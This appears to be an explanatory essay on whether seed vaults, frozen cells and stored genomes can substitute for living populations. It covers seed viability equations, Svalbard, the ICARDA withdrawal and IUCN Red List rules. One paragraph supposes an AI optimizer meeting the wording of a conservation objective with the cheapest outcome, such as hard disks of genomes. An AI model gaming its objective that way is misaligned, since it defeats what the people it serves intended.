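# Frozen cells, seed vaults and stored genomes as substitutes for living organisms

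## What is stored, and what "preserving life" can mean

Ex situ conservation means keeping organisms, or parts of them, outside their natural habitat. Zoos and botanical gardens do this with whole animals and plants. For fifty years or more, conservationists have also used freezers. Seed banks hold dried seeds, and animal biobanks hold sperm, eggs, embryos and cultured cells, mostly in liquid nitrogen at -196 °C. Two of the largest are the Millennium Seed Bank in Sussex, with more than 40,000 plant species, and the Frozen Zoo in San Diego, with more than 1,300 animal species (Ireland, 2025, *Biodiversity on ice*). Such stores are archives in the broad sense that people might later produce living organisms from what they hold. Extracted DNA and computer files of DNA sequences are also archives in this sense, although producing an organism from them is much harder.

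Suppose that collectors sample every species on Earth, taking enough individuals to cover most of each species' genetic variety, and freeze the samples in well-guarded vaults. Over the next century, all the living populations die out, but the samples stay frozen. Whether the collectors have preserved life depends partly on what the samples contain and partly on what the goal was. People who agree completely about the samples can still disagree about what "preserving life" means.

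### Populations, lineages and species

A population is a group of organisms of one species that live in the same area and breed with one another. In a living population, the members reproduce, and selection makes some inherited traits more common over the generations and others rarer. Over time, a population forms a lineage, which is a chain of ancestors and descendants.

Species are harder to define. Biologists have proposed many tests for telling two species apart (whether the groups interbreed, whether they look different, how far their genes differ), but the tests conflict because diverging groups pass them at different times. According to *Phylogeography of the Anaspides richardsoni species clade (Anaspidacea, Anaspidesidae)*, a study of Tasmanian crustaceans, the dominant concept is Kevin de Queiroz's general lineage concept. Under this concept, a species is a segment of a population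 lineage that evolves independently, and the tests are only evidence that a lineage has split. A species in this sense continues through time, whereas a freezer holds material from some of its members, collected in particular years.

### From seeds to sequence data

Archives differ in how much of the organism they keep, and whatever they leave out, somebody has to supply later.

Of the stored forms, a dormant seed preserves the most of the organism, because it contains a whole, viable plant embryo, usually with its own food supply. A grower can raise it without another plant by providing water, soil and the right temperatures, which for some alpine species means three months of snow. However, a curator at the Millennium Seed Bank told Ireland that perhaps 8% of seeds cannot be banked.

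A frozen animal embryo is also a complete young organism, but a mammal's embryo needs a womb. If the species has no females left, the embryo needs a surrogate mother from a related species. Mouse embryos produced offspring after freezing, thawing and transfer in 1972, according to *Research progress on novel bionic cryoprotectants in gamete and embryo cryopreservation*. Biobanks store embryos mainly for mammals. For birds, they store semen and the cells that develop into sperm and eggs, according to *Cryopreservation of Semen in Domestic Animals*. Unlike an embryo, a sperm or an egg carries only half of a genome.

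A cell line comes from one individual, often from a scrap of skin, and technicians multiply the cells in culture before freezing them. Each cell holds the full genome, still packed into chromosomes inside a nucleus. But a thawed skin cell only makes more skin cells. To get an animal by cloning, a laboratory has to move the cell's nucleus into an egg cell that has lost its own, and then find a surrogate mother. The clone also takes its mitochondria, the energy-producing bodies that carry a little DNA of their own, from the egg donor. Turner, Keyte and colleagues (2025), in *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation*, warn that cloning may not work for birds and reptiles at all, because nobody can reach the egg's nucleus at the necessary stage. (All four work with Colossal Biosciences, a company that pursues de-extinction, so they have no reason to understate what cloning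 can do.)

Extracting DNA destroys the cell. A technician bursts the cell open with detergent and uses an enzyme to cut apart the proteins that the DNA winds around, leaving the DNA without its packaging. The Australian Academy of Science's undated explainer, *Could frozen zoos save animals from extinction?*, lists what else would be needed to turn this DNA into an animal: chromosomes whose proteins switch genes on at the right time and place, a nucleus to fold them into, and a cell around the nucleus. The Academy wrote that nobody knew how to make any of these. Producing an animal would also require an egg and, for most mammals, a surrogate.

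A genome sequence is a record of the order of an organism's DNA letters and contains no physical material from the organism. To produce an organism from it, someone would first have to synthesise the DNA and would then face every difficulty that extracted DNA presents. Turner and colleagues report laboratory-built bacterial genomes and yeast chromosomes, the longest on the order of a million letters. Novak (2018) pointed out in *De-Extinction* that plant and animal chromosomes can have hundreds of millions. The practical alternative is to edit chosen stretches of the sequence into the cells of a living relative. This produces a proxy, an organism altered to resemble the lost species or fill its ecological role without being descended from it.

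Ranking the options by convenience nearly reverses the order. A sequence file costs almost nothing to copy. Frozen samples need regular top-ups of liquid nitrogen and their tanks can rupture, so the Australian Academy of Science advises keeping duplicates at independent sites. A breeding herd needs land, food and keepers for as long as it exists.

These archives do not preserve an organism's upbringing or habitat. Novak, who works for Revive & Restore, a non-profit that promotes biotechnology in conservation, explains that genotype and epigenetic conditioning (the effect of environment and rearing on how genes act) together produce the phenotype, the organism's actual traits. Phenotype and context together produce its way of life in its ecosystem. A bird might carry a gene for living in huge flocks but never show the trait unless it grew up in a colony. Samples also need records of their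 origin, pedigree and legal permissions. *Integrating Assisted Reproductive Technologies, Biobanking, and Genomic Rescue for Endangered Wildlife* warns that without them a sample may be scientifically useless or legally unusable.

### Dormancy, freezing and whether a frozen cell is alive

Biologists distinguish dormancy, as in a hibernating bear, from cryptobiosis, as in a frozen embryo. *Moss survival through in situ cryptobiosis after six centuries of glacier burial* defines dormancy as a pause in growth and activity while metabolism continues at a low but measurable rate. In cryptobiosis, all metabolic processes stop but can restart. The biochemist David Keilin, who coined the word in 1959, defined it more loosely to include organisms whose metabolism was "hardly measurable". Dry seeds in a cold vault are somewhere near the boundary between dormancy and cryptobiosis.

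Cryopreservation deliberately halts a cell's activity by cooling it. If the cell cools too fast, water trapped inside it can freeze. If it cools too slowly, it spends too long in increasingly salty liquid, dries out and suffers membrane damage. *Recent Advances in Cryopreservation of Animal Genetic Resources* (Hua, Zhao et al., 2026) compares the two standard ways to limit this damage. Slow freezing lowers the temperature at a controlled rate and uses a protective chemical, such as glycerol, to reduce the amount of ice. Vitrification uses far more of the chemical and much faster cooling, so the liquid turns to glass without forming crystals, but the chemicals can poison the cell at those concentrations. Below -140 °C, molecules practically stop moving, so in theory a sample keeps indefinitely.

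Hua and colleagues distinguish between a cell surviving the thaw and functioning afterwards. A sperm cell, for example, can survive and still be unable to fertilise an egg.

A frozen embryo is neither alive nor dead on the account the philosopher Gilmore gives in *What it is to die*. On this account, to be alive is to be undergoing certain vital processes, and to die is to lose even the capacity for them. A frozen embryo has stopped the processes but kept the capacity. Gilmore uses the example of a dried tardigrade, a tiny animal that returns to normal activity when it gets wet. While dry, it does not move, grow or metabolise, so it does not seem alive, but it is undamaged and will be active again, so it does not seem dead either. Gilmore rejects the assumption that everything must be either alive or dead, which also fails for rocks.

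Some evidence supports the claim that metabolism really stops. Gilmore cites a test in which biologists feed dried nematode worms radioactively labelled glucose and look for the carbon dioxide that metabolism would produce. They find no metabolism, using a method that can detect it at 0.01% of the normal rate. These data cannot settle whether the capacity for metabolism alone is enough for life. Gilmore argues by analogy that an organism is not living merely because it could, just as it is not digesting or breathing merely because it could. He admits that this argument is far from conclusive.

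The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), in its July 2026 revision, defends the opposite usage. In ordinary speech, to die is to lose one's life, and an embryo that thaws and develops plainly never died, so on this view it stayed alive in the freezer. The entry still draws the distinction that concerns Gilmore. It calls a frozen embryo "viable" because it has the capacity for vital activity, and "nonvital" because it is not using that capacity. These terms are useful because they describe the embryo without settling whether it counts as alive. They also mark the widest gap in the ranking of archives, between seeds, embryos and cells that can revive and extracted DNA, which has no vital activity to resume. Producing an animal from that DNA would require someone to build the animal's first cell.

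The sociologist Lemke (2024), in *Anticipating and suspending*, objects to the phrase "latent life" because it implies a hidden remnant of life in the sample. Lemke argues that people can recognise viability only after something has revived. Testing a seed or an embryo also uses it up, so a curator has to infer the state of the remaining samples from how similar ones have fared.

### Four readings of the goal

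On the simplest reading of "preserving life", the goal is met as long as some record of each organism's heritable information exists, whether in a body, a test tube or a file.

On a stricter reading, preserving life means keeping the ability to restore it, by producing living, reproducing organisms from an archive. Much of the writing on biobanks assumes this reading. *Cryopreservation of Fish Spermatogonial Cells* presents frozen banks as a potential way to safeguard all living species and even to "resurrect" extinct ones. Whether a bank achieves this depends on what counts as being able to restore a species. *Towards the Establishment of a Sea Urchin Sperm Biobank* notes that stored sperm cannot bring back a population without eggs, a hatchery and a suitable habitat. It also depends on when the necessary methods must exist. The Frozen Zoo has a motto on its wall that staff should collect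 things for reasons they don't yet understand. This is good advice for collecting but would not work as a test of success, because almost any sample would pass if methods that nobody has yet invented were counted.

"Preserving life" might instead mean keeping organisms alive now. This reading can still include frozen storage, because viable frozen embryos count as living organisms on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's usage. Novak goes further and counts frozen cells as individuals if a laboratory could grow them into animals. By his reckoning, the bucardo, a Pyrenean wild goat that died out in 2000, still has a population of several million, all of them single cells. His argument treats potential individuals as actual ones, and by the same count one live goat would be billions of goats. Because this usage exists, a definition meant to exclude storage needs to specify "metabolising"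 as well as "alive".

The last meaning of "preserving life" is keeping lineages going, so that populations continue to produce descendants. Novak concedes that storage falls short of this. He calls a species "evolutionarily torpid" when it can no longer reproduce unaided and its reproductive resources survive in a freezer. In his view, such a species is not extinct and its lineage is unbroken, but it does not reproduce and so does not evolve.

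A hypothetical case shows how much these readings can differ. A species of marsh vole lives only on one island, and a close relative lives on the mainland. Biologists freeze cells from two hundred island voles of both sexes and sequence their genomes. In this example, cloning works in voles, and the mainland species supplies the eggs and surrogates.

| What happens | Information | Ability to restore | Organisms alive now | Lineage going |
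|---|---|---|---|---|
| The voles breed on the island, with the archive as a backup | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One old male remains, in a zoo | yes | yes | yes | no |
| He dies, and the freezer keeps running | yes | yes | no, unless frozen cells count | no, or paused |
| The freezer fails, and the sequence files survive | yes | no, with present methods | no | no |
| Instead, nobody builds an archive, and the voles breed and evolve for 100,000 years | partly lost | no | yes | yes |

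The readings cannot be ranked so that each includes the ones below it. In the last row the voles are thriving, but some of the original animals' genetic information has disappeared because their descendants have changed. Someone who cared only about information would have to count that as a loss and prefer the row with the dead voles and the surviving files.

Conservationists can leave "preserve life" vague because they share a rough understanding of it and would object to a plan that emptied the forests. This safeguard is missing in an optimizer, which is an agent, such as an AI system, that searches for the action with the highest score on its objective. The objective is the quantity by which it ranks outcomes. If resources are limited, the search will tend towards the outcome that uses the fewest resources while still satisfying the wording of the objective. If the objective is the number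 of species with a complete genome on file, that outcome is a set of hard disks. Requiring that restoration be possible adds freezers and some surrogate animals, and requiring that organisms be alive and metabolising adds perhaps a few caged individuals of each species. Breeding populations count only if the objective includes lineages, and even then someone has to specify how large the populations must be and where they are to live.

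## Seed vaults in Svalbard and at Kew

Seeds are the strongest case for storage because they need less help than any other stored material to become living organisms again. If a freezer can substitute for a living population at all, it should be able to do so with seeds.

The two best-known seed vaults are the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which stores duplicates of the world's crop collections, and the Millennium Seed Bank, which concentrates on wild plants. Norway opened the Svalbard vault in 2008 inside a mountain on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. Each sample there is a packet of roughly 500 seeds from one crop variety or one wild collection. The vault held 1,401,285 samples on 17 June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). About 16,000 more arrived on 13 October from 21 genebanks, which keep seed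 collections for breeders and researchers, as Xinhua reported in *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026). The Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew, opened the Millennium Seed Bank in 2000. When Ireland visited in 2025, the bank held 2.5 billion seeds in 102,467 collections.

At the end of 2025, Svalbard held samples from 6,521 species, an average of about 210 per species. Kew averages two or three collections for each of its 40,000 species. Svalbard can therefore keep a great deal of the variety within wheat or rice, while Kew may have seeds of a wild flower from only one hillside.

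### Drying, sealing and freezing

A fresh seed contains enough water for ice to kill it in a freezer, so drying comes first. At Kew, staff keep the seeds in air at about 15% relative humidity until they stop losing water. What remains depends on the species, because oily seeds hold less water than starchy ones. In a large American collection it came to between 4% and 8% of the seed's weight. Drying also slows ageing, since the chemical reactions that damage a stored seed depend on water. A rule of thumb cited by Solberg, Yndgaard and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term Storage and Longevity of Orthodox Seeds*, is that each percentage point of water removed may double a seed's life, down to the point where the seed is in balance with the dry air. ("Orthodox" is the botanists' word for seeds that survive this treatment.)

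Staff then clean the collection and X-ray a small sample for insect larvae and for seeds that are empty or lack a developed embryo. They count the seeds and move them to a vault at -20 °C. The international genebank standard requires waterproof packaging, because the seeds would otherwise take moisture back from the air. After the seeds have been frozen for at least a month, Kew takes out a few and tries to germinate them.

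Genebank freezers are much warmer than the liquid nitrogen tanks that hold animal cells. At -20 °C, seeds still age, though very slowly, so a seed bank needs to know how long they will stay viable.

### The seed viability equation

In 1980 the seed scientists R. H. Ellis and E. H. Roberts published an equation for the rate at which a batch of seeds (a "seed lot") dies in constant conditions:

v = Ki − p/σ

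Here p is the time in storage and v is the share of seeds that can still germinate, measured in probits. Probits measure distance along a bell curve, so 0 probits corresponds to 50% germination, +1 to 84%, +2 to 98% and −1 to 16%. Ki is the seed lot's starting value of v, and σ is the time it takes to lose one probit.

Probits suit seed survival because the seeds in a lot die at different times. Suppose their lifespans follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share still alive at time p is the area under the curve beyond p, which in probits is (μ − p)/σ, or μ/σ − p/σ. Ki is therefore the mean lifespan divided by the standard deviation. Plotted as a percentage over time, survival follows an S-shaped curve, but in probits it follows a straight line, which a curator can estimate from a handful of tests.

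In December 1986 the Nordic Gene Bank sealed a batch of Danish rye seed in glass ampoules and left it in an abandoned coal mine in Svalbard, where permafrost keeps the temperature at −3.5 °C. *Seed Germination after 30 Years Storage in Permafrost* (Solberg, Brodal and colleagues, 2020) reports that 76% of the seeds germinated at the start and 29% after thirty years. That is a fall from 0.71 to −0.55 probits, or 1.26 probits in thirty years, so σ, the time taken to lose one probit, is 30 ÷ 1.26, or about 24 years. A straight line between the two probit values predicts germination for the years in between.

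| Years in storage | Equation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 5 | 69% | 84% |
| 10 | 61% | 74% |
| 15 | 53% | 51% |
| 20 | 45% | 36% |
| 25 | 37% | 30% |
| 30 | 29% | 29% |

The line fits the data only fairly well. The rye's germination held steady for about ten years and then fell by a whole probit in the next ten, more than twice the average rate. Solberg and Yndgaard's review describes this as a general weakness of the models, which leave out the often long plateau before decline. A curator who tested this rye after ten years would have had little warning. If the line holds beyond the data, 3 or 4% of the seeds will germinate after sixty years and about 0.02% after a century.

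The starting level strongly affects how long a lot takes to fall to 50%. By the equation, this rye reaches 50% after 17 years. A lot with the same σ that started at 98% would take 49 years, although its seeds age at the same rate. This is why *Fitting the decline*, Seeds of Hawaii's online guide to such tests, recommends comparing lots by σ and not by half-life.

A second equation estimates σ from the storage conditions:

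log σ = KE − CW log m − CH t − CQ t²

The logarithms are to base 10, σ is in days, m is the seed's moisture content as a percentage, and t is the temperature in °C. The other four terms are constants that researchers measure for each species. The software package viabilitymetrics lists published values. With its constants for onion, σ for seeds at 5% moisture is about ten years at 20 °C and about 370 years at -18 °C.

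There is reason to doubt the figure of 370 years. Nobody has watched onion seeds for that long, so researchers get their constants by ageing seeds quickly in warm, damp conditions and extrapolating. *Temperature and Seed Storage Longevity* recounts that the original equation came from barley stored at temperatures between 3 and 90 °C, none of them close to a genebank freezer's. Even within the tested range, only about half of Yadav and Ellis's observations of stored wheat agreed well with earlier estimates, and some lots survived longer than estimated.

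### How long seeds have lasted

The Solberg and Yndgaard review compared the half-lives of seeds that genebanks had kept for decades. A half-life is the time a seed lot takes to lose half its initial viability. The median was about 7 years at room temperature. In three American studies, where the seeds had spent some or all of their time at 5 °C, the medians were between 42 and 56 years. A Bulgarian genebank that followed the modern standard throughout, with dry seeds in sealed containers at -18 °C, had a median of 83 years across 28 species.

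These half-lives are mostly projections too. The Bulgarian seeds had been in storage for only 20 to 24 years, and the study's most striking half-lives, 880 years for oats and 847 for wheat, are projected from seeds that had hardly begun to decline. The Bulgarian genebank directly observed a loss of about 0.28 percentage points of germination a year, compared with a little over one point a year in the American studies.

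The reviewers also used the viability equation to predict germination for species in the collections, then compared the predictions with test results. For two of the American collections, predicted germination was typically three to ten times the actual figure. The reviewers blame poor handling, some of it before the seeds reached the genebank. Their comparison somewhat exaggerated the equation's error, because they lacked moisture figures for individual species and assumed the seeds were drier than the collections had reported overall. Still, an error this large can't confidently be attributed to moisture alone, and a planner who relied on the predictions would have left seeds in the freezer for far too long.

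Barley and oat seeds that were dried to about 3% moisture and sealed in Vienna in 1877 still germinated 110 years later, at rates of 90% and 81%, without ever being frozen. Crop seeds of similar age from a Swedish museum, which had not been dried and sealed this way, were all dead.

The Svalbard coal mine experiment was meant to provide direct evidence over a century. The Nordic Gene Bank chose 38 seed lots from 16 crops, dried most of them to between 3% and 5% moisture, and packed a separate set of a thousand seeds from each lot for every planned test up to 2086. According to *Longevity of Plant Pathogens in Dry Agricultural Seeds during 30 Years*, the ampoules sit in a steel container about 285 metres from the mine entrance, under 70 metres of rock; the storage needs no electricity.

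After thirty years, median germination across the lots had fallen from 92% to 80%, but individual lots varied widely. One lettuce lot went from 98% to 99%, while a meadow fescue lot went from 92% to 54%. Lots of the same crop also differed, with one wheat losing 33 percentage points and another losing 1. The two lots that had started with more than 5% moisture, a wheat and the Danish rye, were among the worst. In the researchers' experience, standard genebank drying also leaves seeds with more than 5% moisture. The experiment had no matching seeds at -18 °C, so it could not measure how much a proper freezer would have helped.

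A newer hundred-year experiment inside the Global Seed Vault should eventually show how long seeds last there. It includes 14 crops, with five genetically different lines of each. The last samples went in during 2025, and the first germination tests are due in 2030. Until then, evidence about longevity in the vault comes from seeds stored elsewhere.

On the whole, seeds from wild plants seem to keep as well as seeds from crops, which matters if the goal is to preserve life in general. The review found no clear difference between the two groups, although wild species vary a lot. In the cabbage family, for example, the seeds of one bladderpod had a half-life of 19 years and those of another had a half-life of 164 years.

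### Why stocks must be regrown

Since the seeds are slowly dying, someone has to sow them, raise the plants and harvest new seed before too few are left alive. The genebank standard of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization calls for this when viability falls below 85% of its starting value, or when the packet has too few seeds for three more sowings. Nine of the 38 lots in the coal mine had lost more than 15 percentage points of viability by year thirty. The Danish rye would have fallen below the 85% threshold between its tests at 10 and 12.5 years. At that pace, keeping it for a century would mean growing about eight generations of rye.

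This also applies to the vault in Svalbard, which is run by NordGen, the Nordic countries' shared genebank. NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025* warns that parts of the collection are getting old and that depositors will have to replace them. The vault has no fields for growing new seed, so replacements have to come from the genebanks that sent the original seed.

Regrowing seeds changes the genetic makeup of a stored sample, partly by chance. Suppose 5% of the copies of some gene in a variety have an unusual form. If a genebank raises 50 plants, each with two copies, the probability that none of them carries the unusual form is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If it raises only 10 plants to save space, the probability is 36%. For a form present in only 1% of copies, even a group of 50 plants will lack it more than a third of the time. Later generations cannot recover a lost form,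 so the losses add up.

Selection is another cause, and it begins during storage. Some seeds last longer than others for genetic reasons. In barley, researchers have traced part of the difference to three chromosomes. When staff replant a seed lot whose viability has dropped to 29%, the next generation comes entirely from seeds that were good at surviving storage. Growing conditions then cause further selection. If a variety from a dry hillside has to be regrown at a wet research station, the plants that tolerate wet soil will leave more seed. In crops that cross-pollinate, stray pollen from the next plot can also add genes that the original lacked, unless staff isolate the plants.

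There is no schedule that avoids all of this. Regrowing early, while nearly every seed is alive, limits selection in the freezer but means more generations and more chance losses. Waiting has the opposite effect. Better drying and colder storage help with both, because they reduce the number of generations needed. But even a well-run seed bank keeps a variety by growing it now and then, in small populations and artificial conditions. (What the plants outside are doing in the meantime is a separate matter.)

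Collections of wild plants often contain too little seed to work with. The Millennium Seed Bank and its partners in other countries treat 1,050 seeds from at least 50 parent plants as the minimum for using a collection in restoration. Of these, 500 are the least that could re-establish a lost population, 100 are for working out how to make the species germinate, 50 are for a first test, and 400 are in reserve. Dhanjal-Adams, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the gap*, checked the partnership's holdings of critically endangered plants. The partners had banked 474 of them, about 7% of the total, and fewer than one in ten of those banked met the minimum. Records of seed numbers and recent germination tests were patchy, scoring 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

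### Seeds that die when dried

Some plants cannot be stored in a seed bank because drying kills their seeds. These seeds, which botanists call recalcitrant, are moist and already metabolising when they leave the parent plant. They are common among the tall trees of tropical rainforests, where there is no winter to survive and a seedling that starts growing at once can fill a gap in the canopy before its competitors. Oaks also produce recalcitrant seeds. An acorn puts down a root in autumn and is ready to grow leaves in spring.

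In 2018 Sarah Wyse and two colleagues estimated how many threatened plants have seeds that cannot survive the drying needed for conventional seed banks. They used Kew's storage records for close to 20,000 species to build a statistical model that predicts whether a plant's seeds tolerate drying, based on its relatives, its habitat and the weight of its seeds. They then assessed lists of species, including the Red List of threatened species, using the records where they existed and the model's predictions for untested species. Wyse told Mongabay that an estimated 36% of critically endangered species were unsuitable for conventional seed banks. Very few medicinal plants and wild relatives of crops were unsuitable. She attributed the difference to the many rainforest trees among the most threatened plants.

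The 36% estimate rests heavily on predictions, and a newer study gives lower figures. Dhanjal-Adams and colleagues studied 6,120 critically endangered plants that the Kew partnership has yet to bank, including many that researchers have only predicted to be critically endangered. Depending on the model, between 12% (about 700 plants) and 17% have seeds that would not survive drying. The models left 14% to 65% of the plants unclassified. If all the unclassified plants had such seeds, the total would be 31% under the model that classified the most. The two studies cover different sets of plants, so neither figure refutes the other, but 36% now looks high.

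In response to their finding, Wyse and her colleagues proposed freezing only part of the seed. A technician cuts out the embryo and cools it in liquid nitrogen. An embryo is much smaller than a whole seed, so it can dry and cool quickly enough to avoid some of the damage. For plants with no usable seeds, a laboratory can instead freeze a shoot tip, the growing point of a stem, and later grow a new plant from it. Both methods take little space and could, in principle, preserve most of the plants that seed banks miss.

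Frozen embryos and shoot tips also lack much of what makes seeds such a good archive. An embryo without its food store has to be started on a nutrient medium in a sterile dish. A shoot tip regrows as a copy of the plant it came from, so a genebank needs tips from many plants to preserve genetic variety. Laboratories often have to work out a new procedure for each species. Wyse described cryopreservation as far more labour-intensive and costly than ordinary seed banking, and said it needed much more research. She thought that relying on any form of ex situ conservation for tropical rainforests might be "naïve and dangerous", and that protecting the forests might be the only thing that works.

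### Wars, floods and missing packets

Seed banks are vulnerable. Looters wrecked Iraq's national genebank at Abu Ghraib in 2003. A typhoon flooded the Philippines' national genebank in 2006, and fire struck it in 2012. The usual precaution is to store duplicate seeds elsewhere, but some genebanks still have no backup, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Celebration Meets Urgency at Latest Seed Vault Opening in Svalbard* (2025).

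Other genebanks have had to duplicate their seeds quickly during wars. In 2024, staff at Sudan's genebank rescued seeds from the country's civil war. NordGen dried and packed them again in Sweden, and 1,884 samples reached the vault in February 2025. Ukraine has moved 51,000 samples to the west of the country, away from the front. About 10% of its national collection of more than 154,000 samples is now in Svalbard, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault*.

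The Svalbard vault's one serious scare came in October 2016, when heavy rain sent water into the entrance tunnel. Spitsbergen is normally well below freezing at that time of year. According to *Arks of the Apocalypse*, an article by the journalist Malia Wollan on climatechange.ie, the water short-circuited the electrical system, so the pumps on site were useless. Firefighters pumped out the tunnel until the temperature fell and the remaining water froze, and people from the nearby village broke up the ice with shovels and axes. The seeds, deeper in the mountain, stayed dry.

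The flood did not harm the collection, but the vault depends on electric cooling to keep the seeds at -18 °C. Without it, they would warm to the temperature of the rock, a few degrees below zero, much like the seeds in the coal mine. The coal mine results are therefore a rough guide to the effects of several decades without power. They suggest that most crops would survive, but that lots like the Danish rye would be mostly dead. This may be optimistic, because most of the seeds in the mine were drier than genebank seeds usually are.

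Some small losses are also found only by checking. In 2023 NordGen checked its own deposits and found 12 registered samples missing from their boxes. In 2025 a box broke in transit for the first time, and four samples were missing when staff unpacked it. Because a packet is of little use without its records, NordGen now also attaches a strip of film printed with the sample data to each box, in case the computer files fail.

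### The ICARDA withdrawal

The only genebank that has had to rebuild a collection from Svalbard belongs to the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA), which breeds wheat, barley, lentils, chickpeas and other crops for dry regions. ICARDA's headquarters and main genebank were at Tel Hadya, outside Aleppo. When the Syrian civil war reached Aleppo, the centre had to leave and lost normal access to its collection. By then it had sent duplicates of most of its seeds to Svalbard.

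ICARDA withdrew 38,073 samples from the Svalbard vault in 2015, 54,354 in 2017 and 24,057 in 2019, a total of 116,484. The only other samples withdrawn for regrowing since the vault opened are three of barley, taken by NordGen, and seven of rye, taken by a Swiss institute.

To rebuild a working collection, ICARDA first had to multiply the seeds returned from the vault, because a packet of a few hundred would soon run out once breeders and farmers began requesting them. It did this at new sites in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley and in Morocco. Workers sowed each sample in its own plot, kept it apart from its neighbours, harvested it by hand and dried the new seed. Some of the harvest went into new cold stores in the two countries, and from 2017 some went back to Svalbard. The withdrawals ran over five years, presumably because staff could manage only so many plots in a season. ICARDA continues to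 make deposits. In June 2025 the vault received 2,707 samples from Lebanon, and a year later 1,172 from Morocco, including 302 of chickpeas and 268 of lentils.

ICARDA's case is the best evidence that a frozen collection can replace one that people have lost, but its success depended on more than the seeds. ICARDA had made its duplicates before the war. It also survived as an organisation, which mattered because seeds in the vault remain the depositor's property and the vault cannot give them to anyone else, as News Ghana's *Arctic Seed Vault Hits 1.3 Million Samples in Historic 2026 Deposit* (2026) explains. It had staff who knew the crops, money to pay them, and access to farmland with a suitable climate in peaceful countries. If the war had destroyed the institution as well as the building, the seeds would still be in the vault, but nobody would be ready to sow them.

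The test was also fairly easy. The vault opened in 2008, so none of the seeds had been there for more than eleven years, and most crops show little decline in that time. They were also domesticated plants, which grow in fields that people prepare for them. Kew has seeds of species that no longer grow in the wild, and Ireland was told there that they could be brought "back to life". (How conservationists should classify such species is disputed.) Raising a few plants in a greenhouse would be easier than restoring a wild population, which also needs land where it can live without a gardener, and often particular pollinators or soil fungi. Stored seeds don't provide these.

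## How the Red List counts a species that exists only as seeds

The Red List, the best-known official record of its kind, is where the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts species by their risk of extinction. By 2025 it covered 172,620 species, according to *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026). Governments use it when deciding which species to protect by law, and donors use it when deciding what to fund. Every species on the list gets exactly one category, so IUCN had to decide whether a plant that survives only in a seed vault is extinct.

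### Extinct and Extinct in the Wild

IUCN classes a species as Extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". A species is Extinct in the Wild when it is known to survive only in cultivation, in captivity, or as a naturalised population well outside its past range. For either category, surveyors must have searched all known or likely habitat, in the right seasons and for long enough to suit the species' life cycle.

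Assessors are cautious with both categories because protection and money usually stop once a species is thought to be extinct. Conservationists call giving up on a surviving species in this way the Romeo Error. The term was first used for the Cebu flowerpecker, a Philippine bird that ornithologists had concluded was extinct at least forty years before its rediscovery in 1992. The August 2019 version of the *Red List Guidelines* recommends listing a species as Extinct only if the estimated probability that it has gone is at least 90%, and the same threshold applies to Extinct in the Wild. This threshold is hard to reach. If a survey covers 80% of a plant's habitat, with a 70% chance of noticing the plant where it grows and a 90% chance of identifying it correctly, the chance of finding a species that is still there is only about 50%. Seeds in the soil are even harder to find.

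Under the current IUCN guidelines (2024), even an unfenced population is not wild if it would die out within ten years without intensive help, such as people providing most of its food. Populations helped by nest boxes or anti-poaching patrols can still count as wild. A species that returns to its habitat leaves the Extinct in the Wild category only after the new population has lasted five years or produced viable offspring, whichever takes longer.

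The official total of 48,646 threatened species includes only those classed as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered, not those that are Extinct in the Wild. If the last wild plant of a Critically Endangered species dies while a few survive in a botanic garden, the total falls by one. Akçakaya and colleagues mention that IUCN might be able to add Extinct in the Wild to the definition of "threatened" fairly quickly.

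### Seeds in the soil and seeds in a freezer

Until 2019, the Red List treated seeds differently depending on where they were, as Dalrymple and Abeli (2019) pointed out in *Ex situ seed banks and the IUCN Red List*. A seed in the soil of its natural habitat counted as an "immature individual", so a species could avoid being listed as Extinct even after every grown plant had died. A species that survived only as plants in a botanic garden was listed as Extinct in the Wild, but one that survived only as seeds in a seed bank was listed as Extinct, regardless of how many seeds there were or how well they germinated.

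Dalrymple and Abeli said the definitions did not mention seeds because IUCN had drawn up its categories before the recent advances in seed banking. Seed banks in 74 countries held nearly 57,000 kinds of plant, and about 500 species that were extinct regionally or worldwide had seeds in storage. Their proposal would change the category of only eight species that the Red List classed as globally Extinct, but the list also had 2,722 critically endangered plants. If one of those disappeared from the wild, its eligibility for conservation programmes would depend on the rule on stored seeds.

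The comparison with botanic gardens is the more convincing of the two. Garden plants tend to lose genetic variety, adapt to the garden, cross with their neighbours and pass on diseases. Dry, frozen seeds largely avoid these problems, and they can represent many more parent plants in much less space. It would be strange to give garden plants a better status than seeds when the garden collection is more fragile.

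The comparison with seeds in the soil is weaker. Dalrymple and Abeli stress that a seed starts growing by itself when conditions are right. In the soil this can happen after the next rain, but a seed bank is designed to prevent it. A frozen seed also depends on people, because it will never become a plant unless somebody takes it out and sows it.

### The 2019 rule and its conditions

IUCN's Red List Committee acted on the proposal in August 2019. Dalrymple and Abeli had suggested wording that required only viable seeds or spores in adequate storage. The version in the guidelines is stricter. A plant or fungus can be Extinct in the Wild if it survives only as "viable propagules (e.g. seeds or spores) in adequate storage facilities", provided that effective protocols exist for turning them into reproducing organisms and restoring the species in its habitat. (A propagule is any part of an organism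 that can grow into a new one.)

The first condition is that the propagules are viable. The rule sets no minimum number, germination rate or testing schedule. The Danish rye from the Svalbard coal mine would easily pass even after thirty years there, and a packet with only a handful of live seeds presumably would too. IUCN wants species moved to a higher-risk category without delay, so a species should be listed as Extinct as soon as its last seed dies, though nobody would know that had happened without germination tests.

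Storage must also be "adequate", which the guidelines don't define. Dalrymple (2019), in *Extinct, or 'just' extinct in the wild?*, acknowledged that adequacy would be hard to judge and recommended the standards of the Millennium Seed Bank's partnership as a minimum. In their original article, she and Abeli had also wanted the combined holdings to be large enough for a restoration, but the adopted rule has no explicit test of size. Such a test would matter a great deal, because few of the partnership's collections of critically endangered plants meet its own minimum for restoration.

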